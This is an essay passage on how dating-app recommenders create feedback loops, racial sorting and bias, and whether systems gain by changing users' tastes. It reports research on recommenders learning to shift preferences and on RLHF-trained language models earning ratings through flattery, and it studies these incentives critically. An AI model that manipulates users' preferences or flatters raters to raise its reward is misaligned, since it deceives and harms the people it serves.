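The philosopher Karim Nader, in *Dating Through the Filters*, argues that this loop can deepen racial divisions in dating. Collaborative filtering groups people who behave alike. People of the same race tend to behave alike on dating sites, so the software can group them by race even without data on their race. It then recommends people along racial lines, members match with the people they see, and those matches lead to more recommendations of the same kind. About 80% of OkCupid's users were white, so where software pools everyone's behavior, white users' preferences have the most influence.

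If Asian women as a group rarely like black men's profiles, an algorithm can stop showing a black man to women with similar records, including an Asian woman who would have liked him. This can happen even if race isn't recorded, because the algorithm only needs the correlation.

The later steps are less well supported. Nader bases the claim that recommendations change behavior mainly on Chaney and colleagues' simulation and on OkCupid's false match percentages, which affected messages to particular people. Neither source measured a lasting change in what anyone wanted, though Nader presents the change in behavior as shaping desire.

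Choices can also narrow in more than one way. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Dhillon, 2024) distinguishes the differences between users from the variety within each user's choices. Two men could both see the same women, of every race, which would make the men more alike. Or each could see only women of his own race, which would narrow each man's choices and could make the men less alike. In Dhillon's simulations, algorithms based on past behavior mainly affected the differences between users and had little effect on the variety within each user's choices. If dating works the same way, evidence that a loop makes users more alike gives only limited support to the claim that it confines each of them to one race.

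Hwang and colleagues linked Tinder's growth to fewer same-race marriages, which seems to count against Nader's argument. But marriage records don't show whether Nader is right, because Tinder might have reduced same-race marriages further without a ranking system.

Nader's preferred remedy, taken from Hutson and colleagues, is to mix some random recommendations in with the rest. This would at least give the software a chance to detect its errors.

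### Correcting for whom the platform showed

A platform can also try to correct its records by giving more weight to likes and skips from pairs it rarely showed. Suppose an app draws on two equally large groups and shows a man 90 people from one and 10 from the other. He likes 27 of the 90 and 1 of the 10, or 28% overall. That overstates how much he likes people in general, because the app mostly showed him the group he favors. Inverse propensity scoring divides each result by the chance that the app would display it:

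(27/0.9 + 1/0.1) / (90/0.9 + 10/0.1) = 40/200 = 20%

This is the right answer when he likes 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. But his one like in the second group now counts as much as nine in the first, and one more like there by chance would have raised the estimate to 25%.

*Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno, 2025) adapts this method to platforms where both people must agree to a match. The adapted method estimates how likely the platform was to show each pair. It then caps the largest weights and divides by the total weight, as in the formula above, so that a few rare pairs don't dominate the result.

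In simulated data, the correction raised the share of users who appeared in at least one person's top ten from 50% under a standard method to 76%, with little change in accuracy. The share rose much less on real data, from 42% to 45% among computer scientists who wrote papers together and from 43% to 45% among members of a review site who said they trusted each other. None of the data came from dating. The real records also have the same bias as the training data, since well-known researchers get more chances to collaborate. They are therefore a poor test of whether the correction found good pairs that had never had a chance to meet.

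Weighting cannot make up for pairs the platform never shows. In the two-group example, the app has stopped showing the second group, so that group's record stays at 27 likes from 100 views however much weight those views get. Kawamura and colleagues therefore recommend occasionally showing plausible pairs at random.

Error can come from which profiles appear together, as well as from how often the platform shows each one. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes this error for options that usually appear next to popular ones. On an app that shows three profiles a day, a woman who always appears beside two very popular women may get fewer likes than she would beside other women. Models that account for which options appeared together can reduce it.

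These corrections apply to the data. If members' tastes had moved, a perfectly corrected model would learn the new tastes.

### A gap that can widen without a ranking

Men's and women's behavior can also drift apart through their responses to each other. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating*, built a mathematical model of who writes first. It has equal numbers of men and women, who follow the same rule. Let x and y be the rates at which the average man and the average woman send first messages. The model scales these rates so that 1 is the total number of new contacts, sent and received, that a person is comfortable with. Let s be the rate at which people expect to receive first messages. Then

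dx/dt = (1 − x − y) × |s − y|

dy/dt = (1 − x − y) × |s − x|

The first bracket means people write more until they have as many contacts as they can handle. The second part means they adjust faster when the number of messages they receive is further from what they expected. Suppose men write slightly more at first, and everyone receives fewer messages than they expected. Men then receive fewer messages than women, so they are further from their expectations and increase their writing faster. The difference grows until both sides reach their limit.

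The table gives the solution for a start of 0.11 for men and 0.09 for women.

| Expected rate of incoming messages (s) | Men's final rate | Women's final rate | Difference | Men's rate divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.07 |

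Tan and colleagues measure the gap between how much men and women write as a difference, which grows in three of these four cases. Some of that growth occurs only because everyone writes more. At s = 0.6, men write 22% more than women at both the start and the end. The ratio of men's writing to women's grows in only one case, where people expect slightly more than half of their contacts to come from others.

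The effect was much stronger when the researchers linked each person at random to only about three others. Nearly everyone then ended up either writing as much as they could or not writing at all. A platform that limits members to short lists might have a similar effect, but the model has not been tested on data from one. The model also leaves out whom people like and whether anyone replies, and it doesn't explain why men rather than women start slightly ahead.

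Still, the model suggests that messages can be misleading evidence of interest. Its men and women have the same expectations and the same limits, yet a platform that learned from their messages might infer that the men were keener.

### Segregation without filtering

People with different opinions can also separate without a filtering algorithm. In *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, Törnberg (2025) modeled 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, spread at random over 20 online groups. At each step, one person meets ten random members of their group and moves to another group if too few of the ten share their opinion.

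When people left only if no more than 12% of those they met agreed with them, the groups still became almost completely separate. Anyone who met two allies among ten people would have stayed. In an evenly mixed group, the chance of meeting fewer than two is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. But when someone does leave, those who shared their opinion have one fewer ally and become more likely to leave too. Over many thousands of steps, these departures separate the groups.

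Törnberg says this happens without a preference for similar people, although everyone in the model has a mild one. The groups also average only five people, which probably makes them easier to tip. Still, the model shows that mild preferences can produce strong separation without any ranking.

Törnberg goes further and suggests that filtering could keep groups mixed, because people who see more of those who agree with them have less reason to leave. The model contains no filter, so it does not test this suggestion, but the idea is plausible for dating. A Jewish woman who sees enough Jewish men on Tinder may not feel the need to move to Jdate, and her staying would give those men a reason to stay too.

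The model probably fits dating best when people move between apps. Leaving an app changes the pool for everyone who remains, while skipping a profile affects other people much less. For much the same reason, Törnberg doesn't expect this kind of separation in networks where people only drop individual contacts.

If an app's members mostly match within their own race, that alone does not show that its ranking algorithm is responsible. Members could have sorted themselves by choosing that app, or by writing only to people they expected to reply.

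### How to tell the loops apart

A platform can look for errors in its own data by exploring, which means deliberately showing users some people the ranking would pass over. Suppose the app in the first example had picked between the two groups at random in 10% of views. The second group would have received at least 500 of the next 10,000 views, and its record would have risen from 27% to about 29.5%.

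Exploration reduces matches when the ranking is right. In Çeldir's simulation of the Korean platform, showing men random women produced about a third as many matches as ranking women to maximize matches. If that ratio held elsewhere, making 10% of views random would reduce matches by about 7%.

Random views also test the model's predictions. If the model predicts that members will like 27% of the second group, but they like 30% of those they see at random, the model underestimates how often members like people in that group. About 1,750 random views would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size.

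But random views alone can't show where a real preference came from. Members who like 33% of the first group and 30% of the second may have had that preference before they joined. To find out, the platform could run the earlier proposed experiment on lasting preferences with an unranked comparison group, whose members see eligible profiles in random order. If the ranked members liked 33% of the first group in the final test and the unranked members liked 30%, the ranking would have changed how people responded. Detecting that difference would take roughly 3,800 views of the first group from the ranked members and as many from the unranked members, and more if each member supplied many of the views.

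The unranked members' likes must stay out of the data that trains the ranking. Otherwise the model would use them to correct its 27% estimate for the second group and start showing that group to ranked members again, which would remove the error the experiment was meant to measure.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of contamination symbiosis bias and reports signs of it in a large commercial recommendation system. The company had tested an algorithm that promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with the promoted content was higher where tastes had overlapped more with those of the test countries. Data from the test had apparently changed what the old algorithm recommended.

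Training each algorithm only on its own users' data reduces the problem, but Brennan and colleagues point out that each then has less data to learn from, which may weaken one more than the other. On a dating platform, the two groups of members would also compete for the same people. Running the experiment in separate regions, as CoupLink did with its limit on exposure, and training a separate model in each would deal with both problems, though it would take several regions to rule out local events as the cause of any difference.

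No dating platform seems to have published such an experiment. The contamination Brennan and colleagues found is field evidence that recommendations can affect later ones through shared data. The evidence that repeated training makes people's choices more alike, or pulls a minority's records toward the majority's, comes from simulations, none of them of dating. In the loop through people, a ranking changes members' tastes and then learns from the change. No one has yet measured even the change in tastes over more than a few days.

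## Why a system trained on preferences might gain by changing them

The fifth premise is that a system rewarded for people's choices can increase its reward by changing those people. Evidence of a feedback loop would not establish this, because a system can shift people's tastes and learn from the shift without increasing its reward. Nobody at the company has to want the shift. Software that tries different rankings and keeps the one that collects the most likes could settle on a ranking that changes people, simply because that ranking collected the most.

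### A ranking that pays off later

Suppose a platform can show Leo one of two rankings for the next six months. The varied ranking includes many kinds of women, and he likes 20% of the profiles throughout. The narrow ranking shows mostly one kind. He likes only 15% of those profiles in the first three months, but his taste shifts toward them, and he likes 35% in the next three.

| Likes per view, added up | Varied ranking | Narrow ranking |
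|---|---|---|
| First period only | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both periods, by his taste at the time | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both periods, by his original taste | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A system that counts only likes in the first period would choose the varied ranking. One that counts likes in both periods would choose the narrow ranking, although that ranking scores lower by Leo's original taste. If a like in the second period is worth only a fraction *d* of a like now, the narrow ranking still gets the higher total whenever 0.15 + 0.35*d* is greater than 0.20 + 0.20*d*, that is, whenever *d* is above one-third.

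The system can gain this way only if Leo's taste can be influenced, the reward counts what he does afterwards, and the system can find the strategy. Software that tried the narrow ranking for a week and dropped it because it yielded only 15% would never discover the 35%.

Simulations show that ordinary learning methods can find such strategies. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, on a simple media recommendation problem. The algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that a designer can create the problem by accident. Adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a system learns, could make the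 system act on an incentive to change users that had not previously affected its behavior. Both meta-learning and Q-learning sometimes failed their tests for this behavior, but passed with a safeguard the researchers designed. In all this work the researchers decided how easily the users would change, so it is evidence about the third condition and not the first.

### Estimating and penalizing shifts in taste

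*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies predict how a new ranking algorithm would change users before releasing it. The method trains a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network learns to estimate each user's current preferences by predicting the user's next choice. The researchers can then simulate the new algorithm. It picks a list, a simulated user chooses from it, and the network updates its estimate of what that user will want next.

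The researchers judge the predicted changes by comparing them with "safe shifts", meaning changes the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, which they define as the change that would happen if the recommendations were random. They score the items a user chose under the new ranking by the preferences that person would have had under each safe shift. If the items score well only by the user's new preferences, the ranking's success depends on having changed the user.

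The researchers add both scores to the ordinary reward. Suppose Leo's taste would have stayed the same if he had seen random profiles. The narrow ranking then totals 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.10, and the varied ranking totals 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.20, so the system chooses the varied one. If the designers had added only one of the two scores, the rankings would have tied at 0.80. The result depends on how much weight the designers give to safe shifts.

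Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted toward those the recommendations made easier to satisfy. They compared short-sighted rankings with long-term ones that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time.

| Ranking | Engagement | Score by original preferences | Score by natural preferences |
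|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, ordinary reward | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, ordinary reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, adjusted reward | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, adjusted reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term ranking with the ordinary reward got the most engagement, but from items that users would originally have valued at slightly below zero. Adjusting the reward prevented this but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes that drop as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company would certainly notice. Even the short-sighted ranking moved users away from their original preferences, though by less, so a system can change people without being able to plan for it.

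The researchers trained these rankings directly on the simulated users, which a company could not safely do with real ones. When they trained the long-term ranking on the network's predictions instead, the adjustment worked nearly as well. But the network overestimated how the ranking with the ordinary reward would score by original preferences, predicting 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A company that relied on such a model might release a ranking it should have stopped, even if the model correctly identified which of two rankings was worse.

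The researchers also designed the simulation so that a system would gain by changing users, and they assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when that assumption was somewhat wrong. On a dating platform it could be very wrong, because people skip profiles they like for fear of rejection and swipe to influence the algorithm. The method treats any change outside the safe list as suspect. If Clara, the woman in the earlier example, discovered that she liked teachers because a ranking kept showing them to her, the method would count that against the ranking.

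### When the reward function itself changes

A later paper, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, deals with this difficulty more generally. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and most methods of aligning AI with what people want assume that each person has one fixed rule. The researchers instead let the rule change. At each step the world is in a state *s*, the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, and the system takes an action *a*. The action affects both the next state of the world, *s′*, and the next θ. The score for the step is

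R_θ(s, a, s′)

The cognitive state θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The same event can get different scores under different values of θ, so someone has to decide which value to use.

In the paper's main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so his first exposure scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. Three exposures total +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his scores at the time of each exposure will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would want it to keep showing them, so no course of action is best by both standards. The paper calls this normative ambiguity. It also points out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with exactly the same numbers, so the scores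 alone cannot distinguish Bob's conversion from a good education.

The paper compares eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to Leo, again assuming that his taste would not have changed without the system.

| Objective | Whose taste counts | Ranking chosen | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His taste at each moment | Narrow | Rewards making him easier to please |
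| Final reward | His taste at the end | Narrow | Ignores what he wanted before he changed |
| Initial reward | His taste at the start | Varied | Can hold him to tastes he would outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes he would have had without the system | Varied | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | His taste at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter its course | Varied | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
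| Myopic reward | His taste now, with no regard for later | Varied | Misses harm that comes later |
| Privileged reward | A taste the designers consider correct | Depends on that taste | Someone must decide what he should want |
| ParetoUD | Every taste he could come to have | Only one that all of them rate at least as highly as having no system | May permit nothing |

Real-time and final reward permit undue influence because the changed person's approval counts in favor of the change. Most of the others avoid this by giving that approval little or no weight, even when the change is welcome. If Leo is delighted with his new taste, the narrow ranking still scores 0.30 under initial reward.

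A system that optimizes for initial reward can also push people to change. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry after he had come to hate it.

Making a system short-sighted removes some incentives to change people's preferences. Suppose the narrow ranking had earned no likes in the first period. It would have lost 0.20 compared with the varied ranking and gained 0.15 in every later period, so its total would be higher after two more periods. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting with two reward functions. If the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will always gain more from the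 change than it loses. But a short-sighted system also misses delayed harm. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people trust the recommendations less later, and only a system that counts later clicks has an incentive to avoid it. That was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Limits on influence and the risk of holding people back

Since then, some researchers have argued that designers should regulate influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints, which they call meta-preferences. The system should not set people's immediate wants against their deeper values, leave them with a result they would reject on reflection, shift their preferences too far or too fast,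 make their factual beliefs less accurate, or close off their options when it is unsure what they want.

The limit on shifts is the most precise of these. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and caps the gap both at any moment and in total over time. The baseline could be no system at all or an alternative to it, such as a human tutor in place of educational software.

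If we measure Leo's taste by how often he likes the kind of woman in the narrow ranking, it moves by 0.20, so a limit of 0.10 would rule that ranking out. The same limit would rule out whatever raised Clara's liking for teachers from one in twenty to one in five. A limit on the size of a change applies equally to good and bad changes. The constraint about reflection is meant to help with that, but it relies on the person's judgment at the end of the process, when Leo may approve of the change. The constraint on factual beliefs is easier to apply, because OkCupid's false match percentages would violate it however the members' preferences moved. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the limits or how to measure preferences, and they report no experiments.

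Strict limits carry their own risk, which is that a system might hold people to their old preferences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled this for personal AI assistants. Let V be a user's values, M the assistant's picture of them, and E the values that best suit current social conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people, the model is

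dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user toward its picture of them with strength α, experience pulls the user toward E with strength *w*, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user's values end up behind them by

v × (α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, and *w* 0.05), the lag is 40*v*. With no pull from the assistant, it would be 20*v*, so an assistant that faithfully reflects what a person used to value doubles the lag. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24*v*.

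A dating platform could have a similar effect if it kept ranking people by what they liked two years ago. But the model assumes that one set of values is best at any given time and counts distance from it as a loss. One of the men Ji interviewed felt that a platform was pressing him to want a younger woman. If that preference is the prevailing norm, the model would count his resistance as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence when the user falls out of step with current conditions, but it would still need a way to determine which values those conditions call for.

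### Whether dating platforms meet the conditions

For dating platforms, even the first condition is uncertain, since no study has found a lasting shift in taste like Leo's.

The reward rarely seems to count behavior far in the future. CoupLink ranks people by the chance of a match that day. The method of Kishimoto and colleagues considers whether members will stay another month. The Texas app's algorithm accounted for members becoming pickier after a match. It is the closest documented case to the fifth premise, because the system gained matches by planning around its own effect on people. But the researchers had written that effect into the algorithm, which mostly worked to counteract the change, and they had measured the effect for only about three days. Tinder and Hinge don't disclose how far ahead their systems look.

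A company can select for long-term effects even if its software cannot plan ahead. If it compared Leo's two rankings for six months and kept the one with more likes, it would choose the narrow ranking. The company's testing would then act as an outer learning process, much like the one that Krueger and colleagues added to their systems. Technology companies sometimes run tests that long. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements people heard, and some effects more than doubled between two months and a year. The results from Houston and CoupLink cover only a week or two, which is far too short to detect a slow shift in taste.

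But longer tests don't necessarily favor narrower recommendations. The same paper describes a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied for over four months. The number of daily viewers rose, and the increase grew over time.

Dating platforms also lose members when they succeed. The narrow ranking gets more likes overall only if more than a third of the members like Leo stay for the second period, assuming equally many stay under both rankings. A system can also gain by choosing a ranking that leads fewer members to leave. Suppose one ranking gets 0.20 likes per view but half the members find partners and leave, while another gets 0.18 and only a tenth leave. Over two periods, the first ranking collects 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 likes per original member, and the second collects 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.34. A system that counted both periods would choose the second ranking,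 even though it is worse for members, without changing anyone's taste. For a dating company, keeping people single may be an easier way to gain from their later behavior than changing what they want.

The need for a reply also limits the gain from changing tastes. In the first section's example, A had a 0.1 chance of liking C, who replies readily, and showing her to him had a 0.012 probability of producing a match. If the platform could double his chance of liking her, the probability of a match would double to 0.024. But it could not usefully do this with a thousand men at once, because C can answer only a few of them. A video service does not have this limit, since one video can satisfy everyone who learns to like it.

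The fifth premise is therefore correct about what some systems could do, and simulations support it. There is no direct evidence that any dating platform gains by changing its members' tastes, and what is known about how these platforms work suggests most have a weak incentive to do so.

### Training AI on human ratings

The same problem arises in preference-based alignment, which trains AI on people's choices, ratings or stated wishes so that it does what they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. The language model may earn better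 ratings by flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information.

Ratings of AI can be weak evidence of what benefits people, just as likes on dating platforms are weak evidence of whom people will enjoy meeting. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three versions of a chatbot without telling them how the versions differed. The sycophantic version affirmed the person's views, the neutral one set out several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned what the person thought. The sycophantic version was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue talking to. Those who preferred it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

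In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. Their preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than the chatbot was also weaker. Training a model on the choices in the first experiment would have made it more sycophantic, and the second experiment suggests that this would have left its users slightly worse off.

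The harm was small, however. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their general mood was no worse. The researchers had also picked topics on which agreement was likely to be harmful, such as neglecting sleep. The people who chose a chatbot and the people whose satisfaction fell were in different experiments, so it isn't known whether those who prefer sycophancy are the ones it harms. People's choices are still evidence of what is good for them, since feeling understood is worth something, but that evidence isn't conclusive.

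### Ratings depend on what people have seen

A dating platform gets no evidence about pairs it never shows, and a language model's developers get no ratings of answers they never offer. If every answer in a comparison is flattering, developers can't learn from the ratings that some people would prefer a frank one. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people both a sycophantic chatbot and one that wasn't, 45.4% preferred the one that wasn't.

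This problem is easier to solve for language models than for dating. Developers can generate whatever kind of answer is missing and ask people to rate it, with little burden on anyone, whereas a dating platform has to take up two real people's attention to learn about an unlikely pair.

People's past experiences also affect their choices, and this effect is harder to correct. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

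Most of the difference between the groups seems to come from people who found talking to a stranger less uncomfortable than they had expected, rather than from people who wanted more of a chatbot after five minutes with it. By the group sizes the paper reports, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had wanted an AI to begin with. After the conversation, the AI group had barely moved, while the human group had moved 17 points toward people. The comparison is rough because the later question was worded differently, specifying a human stranger. The human group also rated their partners as much less judgmental after the conversation than before it.

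This is probably a change in beliefs rather than underlying desires, so it would not count as preference change under the test used earlier. It still matters for training, because the same people would give different feedback before and after the conversation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should find out why feedback has changed before deciding what to do with it. Later answers deserve more weight if people were working out what they valued as they answered, but if they were merely inconsistent, the training method should tolerate the noise. Someone who has learned that strangers are kinder than expected belongs in the first category, while someone whom a chatbot has flattered into returning may belong in neither.

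### Effects that no single user can report

A man's ratings of the profiles on his list cannot capture effects that appear only across many people, such as the woman at the top having a hundred other admirers or couples in his city becoming closer in age. Ratings of an AI assistant leave out such effects too. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work, giving each person good reason to rate the tool highly, but made the group's work less diverse.

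An extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues has a version of this effect. In it, institutions respond to what people value, so users' values and social conditions affect each other. If people learn from conditions as fast as institutions respond to people, and the assistant has no pull on users' values, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the paper's default settings for the assistant, it changes at a third of that speed. Users would be unlikely to notice the slowdown from how accurate the assistant seems, because its estimate of their values is closer when society changes more slowly. A stronger pull would therefore make the assistant seem more accurate.

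The paper also warns that groups with different values could converge on an average that suits none of them. But in the calculation behind this warning, conditions are constant and the assistant stops influencing users once its model of each one is accurate. The convergence therefore comes entirely from people's influence on one another, not from the AI.

Popular members of a dating platform can receive more interest than they can handle, so one man's match can take away another man's chance. This effect does not carry over to AI assistants, because an assistant can give the same good answer to a million people. An assistant's group effects are more likely to come from making people similar than from making them compete, though so far the evidence that it makes their values more similar comes mainly from models.

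### Why slow change needs a comparison group

People's ideals for a partner change over the years whether or not they use an app, and their relations with an AI model can also change for reasons unrelated to its design. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalized language models over repeated sessions. Several effects grew with the number of sessions by similar amounts in every group. For example, people felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves. Without the other groups for comparison, a developer testing personalization might have credited it with changes that came from repeated use or from participants getting used to the study.

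Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences moved toward AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is better evidence of a continuing shift than the five-minute experiment, because it doesn't depend on a question asked immediately after one chat. But everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the results can be used to compare kinds of conversation, but not to tell how preferences would have moved without a chatbot. The researchers also didn't check whether the change lasted after the 28 days.

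Ibrahim and colleagues did include a group without a chatbot. Participants' greater willingness to ask a sycophantic chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted, while their feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing. The three-week study was too short to tell whether either would level off.

A comparison group is necessary but not sufficient. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that randomized trials of AI tend to be short and that people behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Field studies can follow whole populations for longer, but they can't establish causes. Simulated users tend to drift away from realistic behavior. As more people use AI every day, it will also become harder to recruit a group that doesn't use it. Experiments that compare two versions of an assistant avoid that problem but miss any effect both versions share.

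### How AI assistants differ from dating platforms

The most important difference for the fifth premise is whose feedback trains the system. CoupLink updates its models daily on the same members it ranks, so a change in their taste can quickly affect its results. In the usual form of training on human ratings, the raters may never use the finished model. Changing what a rater wants in general brings no later reward unless that person rates again, but persuading the rater that the current answer is good earns a reward immediately. Such training is therefore more likely to produce flattery than gradual efforts to change people's values. An assistant trained continually on its own users' reactions would be closer to a dating platform in this respect.

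An assistant would also gain more from a long relationship with its user. A couple who are happy with the match a dating platform made may both delete the app, but someone who is happy with an assistant usually keeps using it. A dating platform can profit only so much from shaping one side's taste because the other side also has to agree to a match, a limit that an assistant doesn't face.

Assistants also have more ways to influence people. A ranking can only reorder existing profiles, while an assistant can write a new argument for each user. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. No dating study has found an influence that lasted so long. The conversations changed people's beliefs, and most people would consider the change good. This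 is the reverse of Bob's case, and an objective that forbade all influence would have prevented both.

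## When changing or overriding romantic preferences is wrong

Designers who don't want to forbid all influence need a standard for telling when influence wrongs someone. On a dating platform, that standard has to cover both well-meant attempts to reduce racial exclusion and a company's efforts to collect more likes.

### Influence, manipulation and override

A platform influences people when it has any effect on what they want or whom they choose. Every ranking does this, since people can like only the profiles they see. A platform overrides people when it acts against a wish they have expressed, whether or not the wish changes. Coffee Meets Bagel did this when it kept showing men from one ethnic group to a woman who had said she had no ethnic preference.

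*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, which reduces that person's autonomy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation must also be hidden. Ashton and Franklin disagree, because a person can know how a technique works and still give in to it.

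Suppose a platform removes its race filter. A man who had set the filter now sees people he asked not to see, so the platform has overridden his wish about whom to look at. It hasn't overridden his choice of partner, because he can still skip all of them. It hasn't manipulated him either, if it only wanted to give those people a chance and wasn't trying to change his taste.

A platform might instead keep the filter but show more varied profiles, and tell members that it does. If the aim is to broaden members' tastes, then under Ashton and Franklin's definition this manipulates anyone who hasn't agreed to it. For those who think manipulation must be hidden, it isn't manipulation. Letting members turn the variety off would narrow the disagreement, because leaving it on after being notified is a kind of permission, though a weak one if few people read notices.

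If the platform does the same thing in secret, it is manipulation by both definitions, provided the company means to change what people want. The company might instead be trying to learn members' tastes, for example by showing some random profiles to check its predictions, which also adds variety without telling members. Ordinary rankings are secret too, so a member who objects to a varied ranking because nobody told him about it has the same reason to object to the ranking it replaced.

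### The argument for redesigning platforms

The best-known case for intervening comes from Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Desire*, who studied dating and hookup apps in the United States. Hutson (2019), in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias*, added that platforms cannot remain neutral. Together, the two pieces make roughly this argument:

1. Social conditions partly produce people's romantic preferences.
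2. Platforms already influence whom people choose.
3. No design is neutral, so a platform can't avoid influence by leaving things as they are.
4. Designers should therefore use their influence to reduce racial exclusion.

The proposed changes are mostly mild. Lefkowitz reports that they include inclusive messages, algorithms that don't discriminate, and ways for people to describe themselves other than by race. The Japanese gay app 9Monsters, for example, sorts users into nine kinds of fictional monster. The gay app Hornet is stricter and bars users from mentioning race or racial preferences in their profiles.

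One objection to changing people's romantic preferences is that a preference can come from culture and still belong to the person who has it. People also pick up their religion and sense of humor from those around them, but that doesn't entitle a company to change either one.

In *Sexual Racism*, Bedi gives another reason to intervene that doesn't depend on where preferences come from. He argues that the opportunity for a reciprocal romantic relationship is a matter of justice, and that choosing partners in ways that reinforce racial hierarchy or stereotypes is unjust. This argument is stronger, but it applies to fewer people. A woman who looks for men of her own group because they share her language, or know what it is like to face racism, isn't necessarily ranking racial groups, though her swipes could look the same as those of someone who is.

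Hutson and colleagues also argue that same-race pairing affects people outside the couple. In Ionescu and colleagues' summary of the argument, it contributes to segregation and to income inequality between races. Even if it does, a redesign might do little to reduce either, because redesigns had only a small effect on same-race pairing in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation.

There is good evidence that platforms already influence people's choices, but not that they change people's lasting tastes. Lefkowitz reports research in which men who used the platforms heavily viewed multiculturalism less favorably and found sexual racism more acceptable, but men with those views may use the platforms more. Influence over choices is enough to give designers some responsibility, so the argument doesn't depend on this research.

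That influence also complicates the appeal to sexual autonomy. In a summary of his work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Nader points out that users have little control over algorithmic filtering, so an app can interfere with their romantic and sexual autonomy. An app that never shows a woman a man she would have liked also takes a choice away from her.

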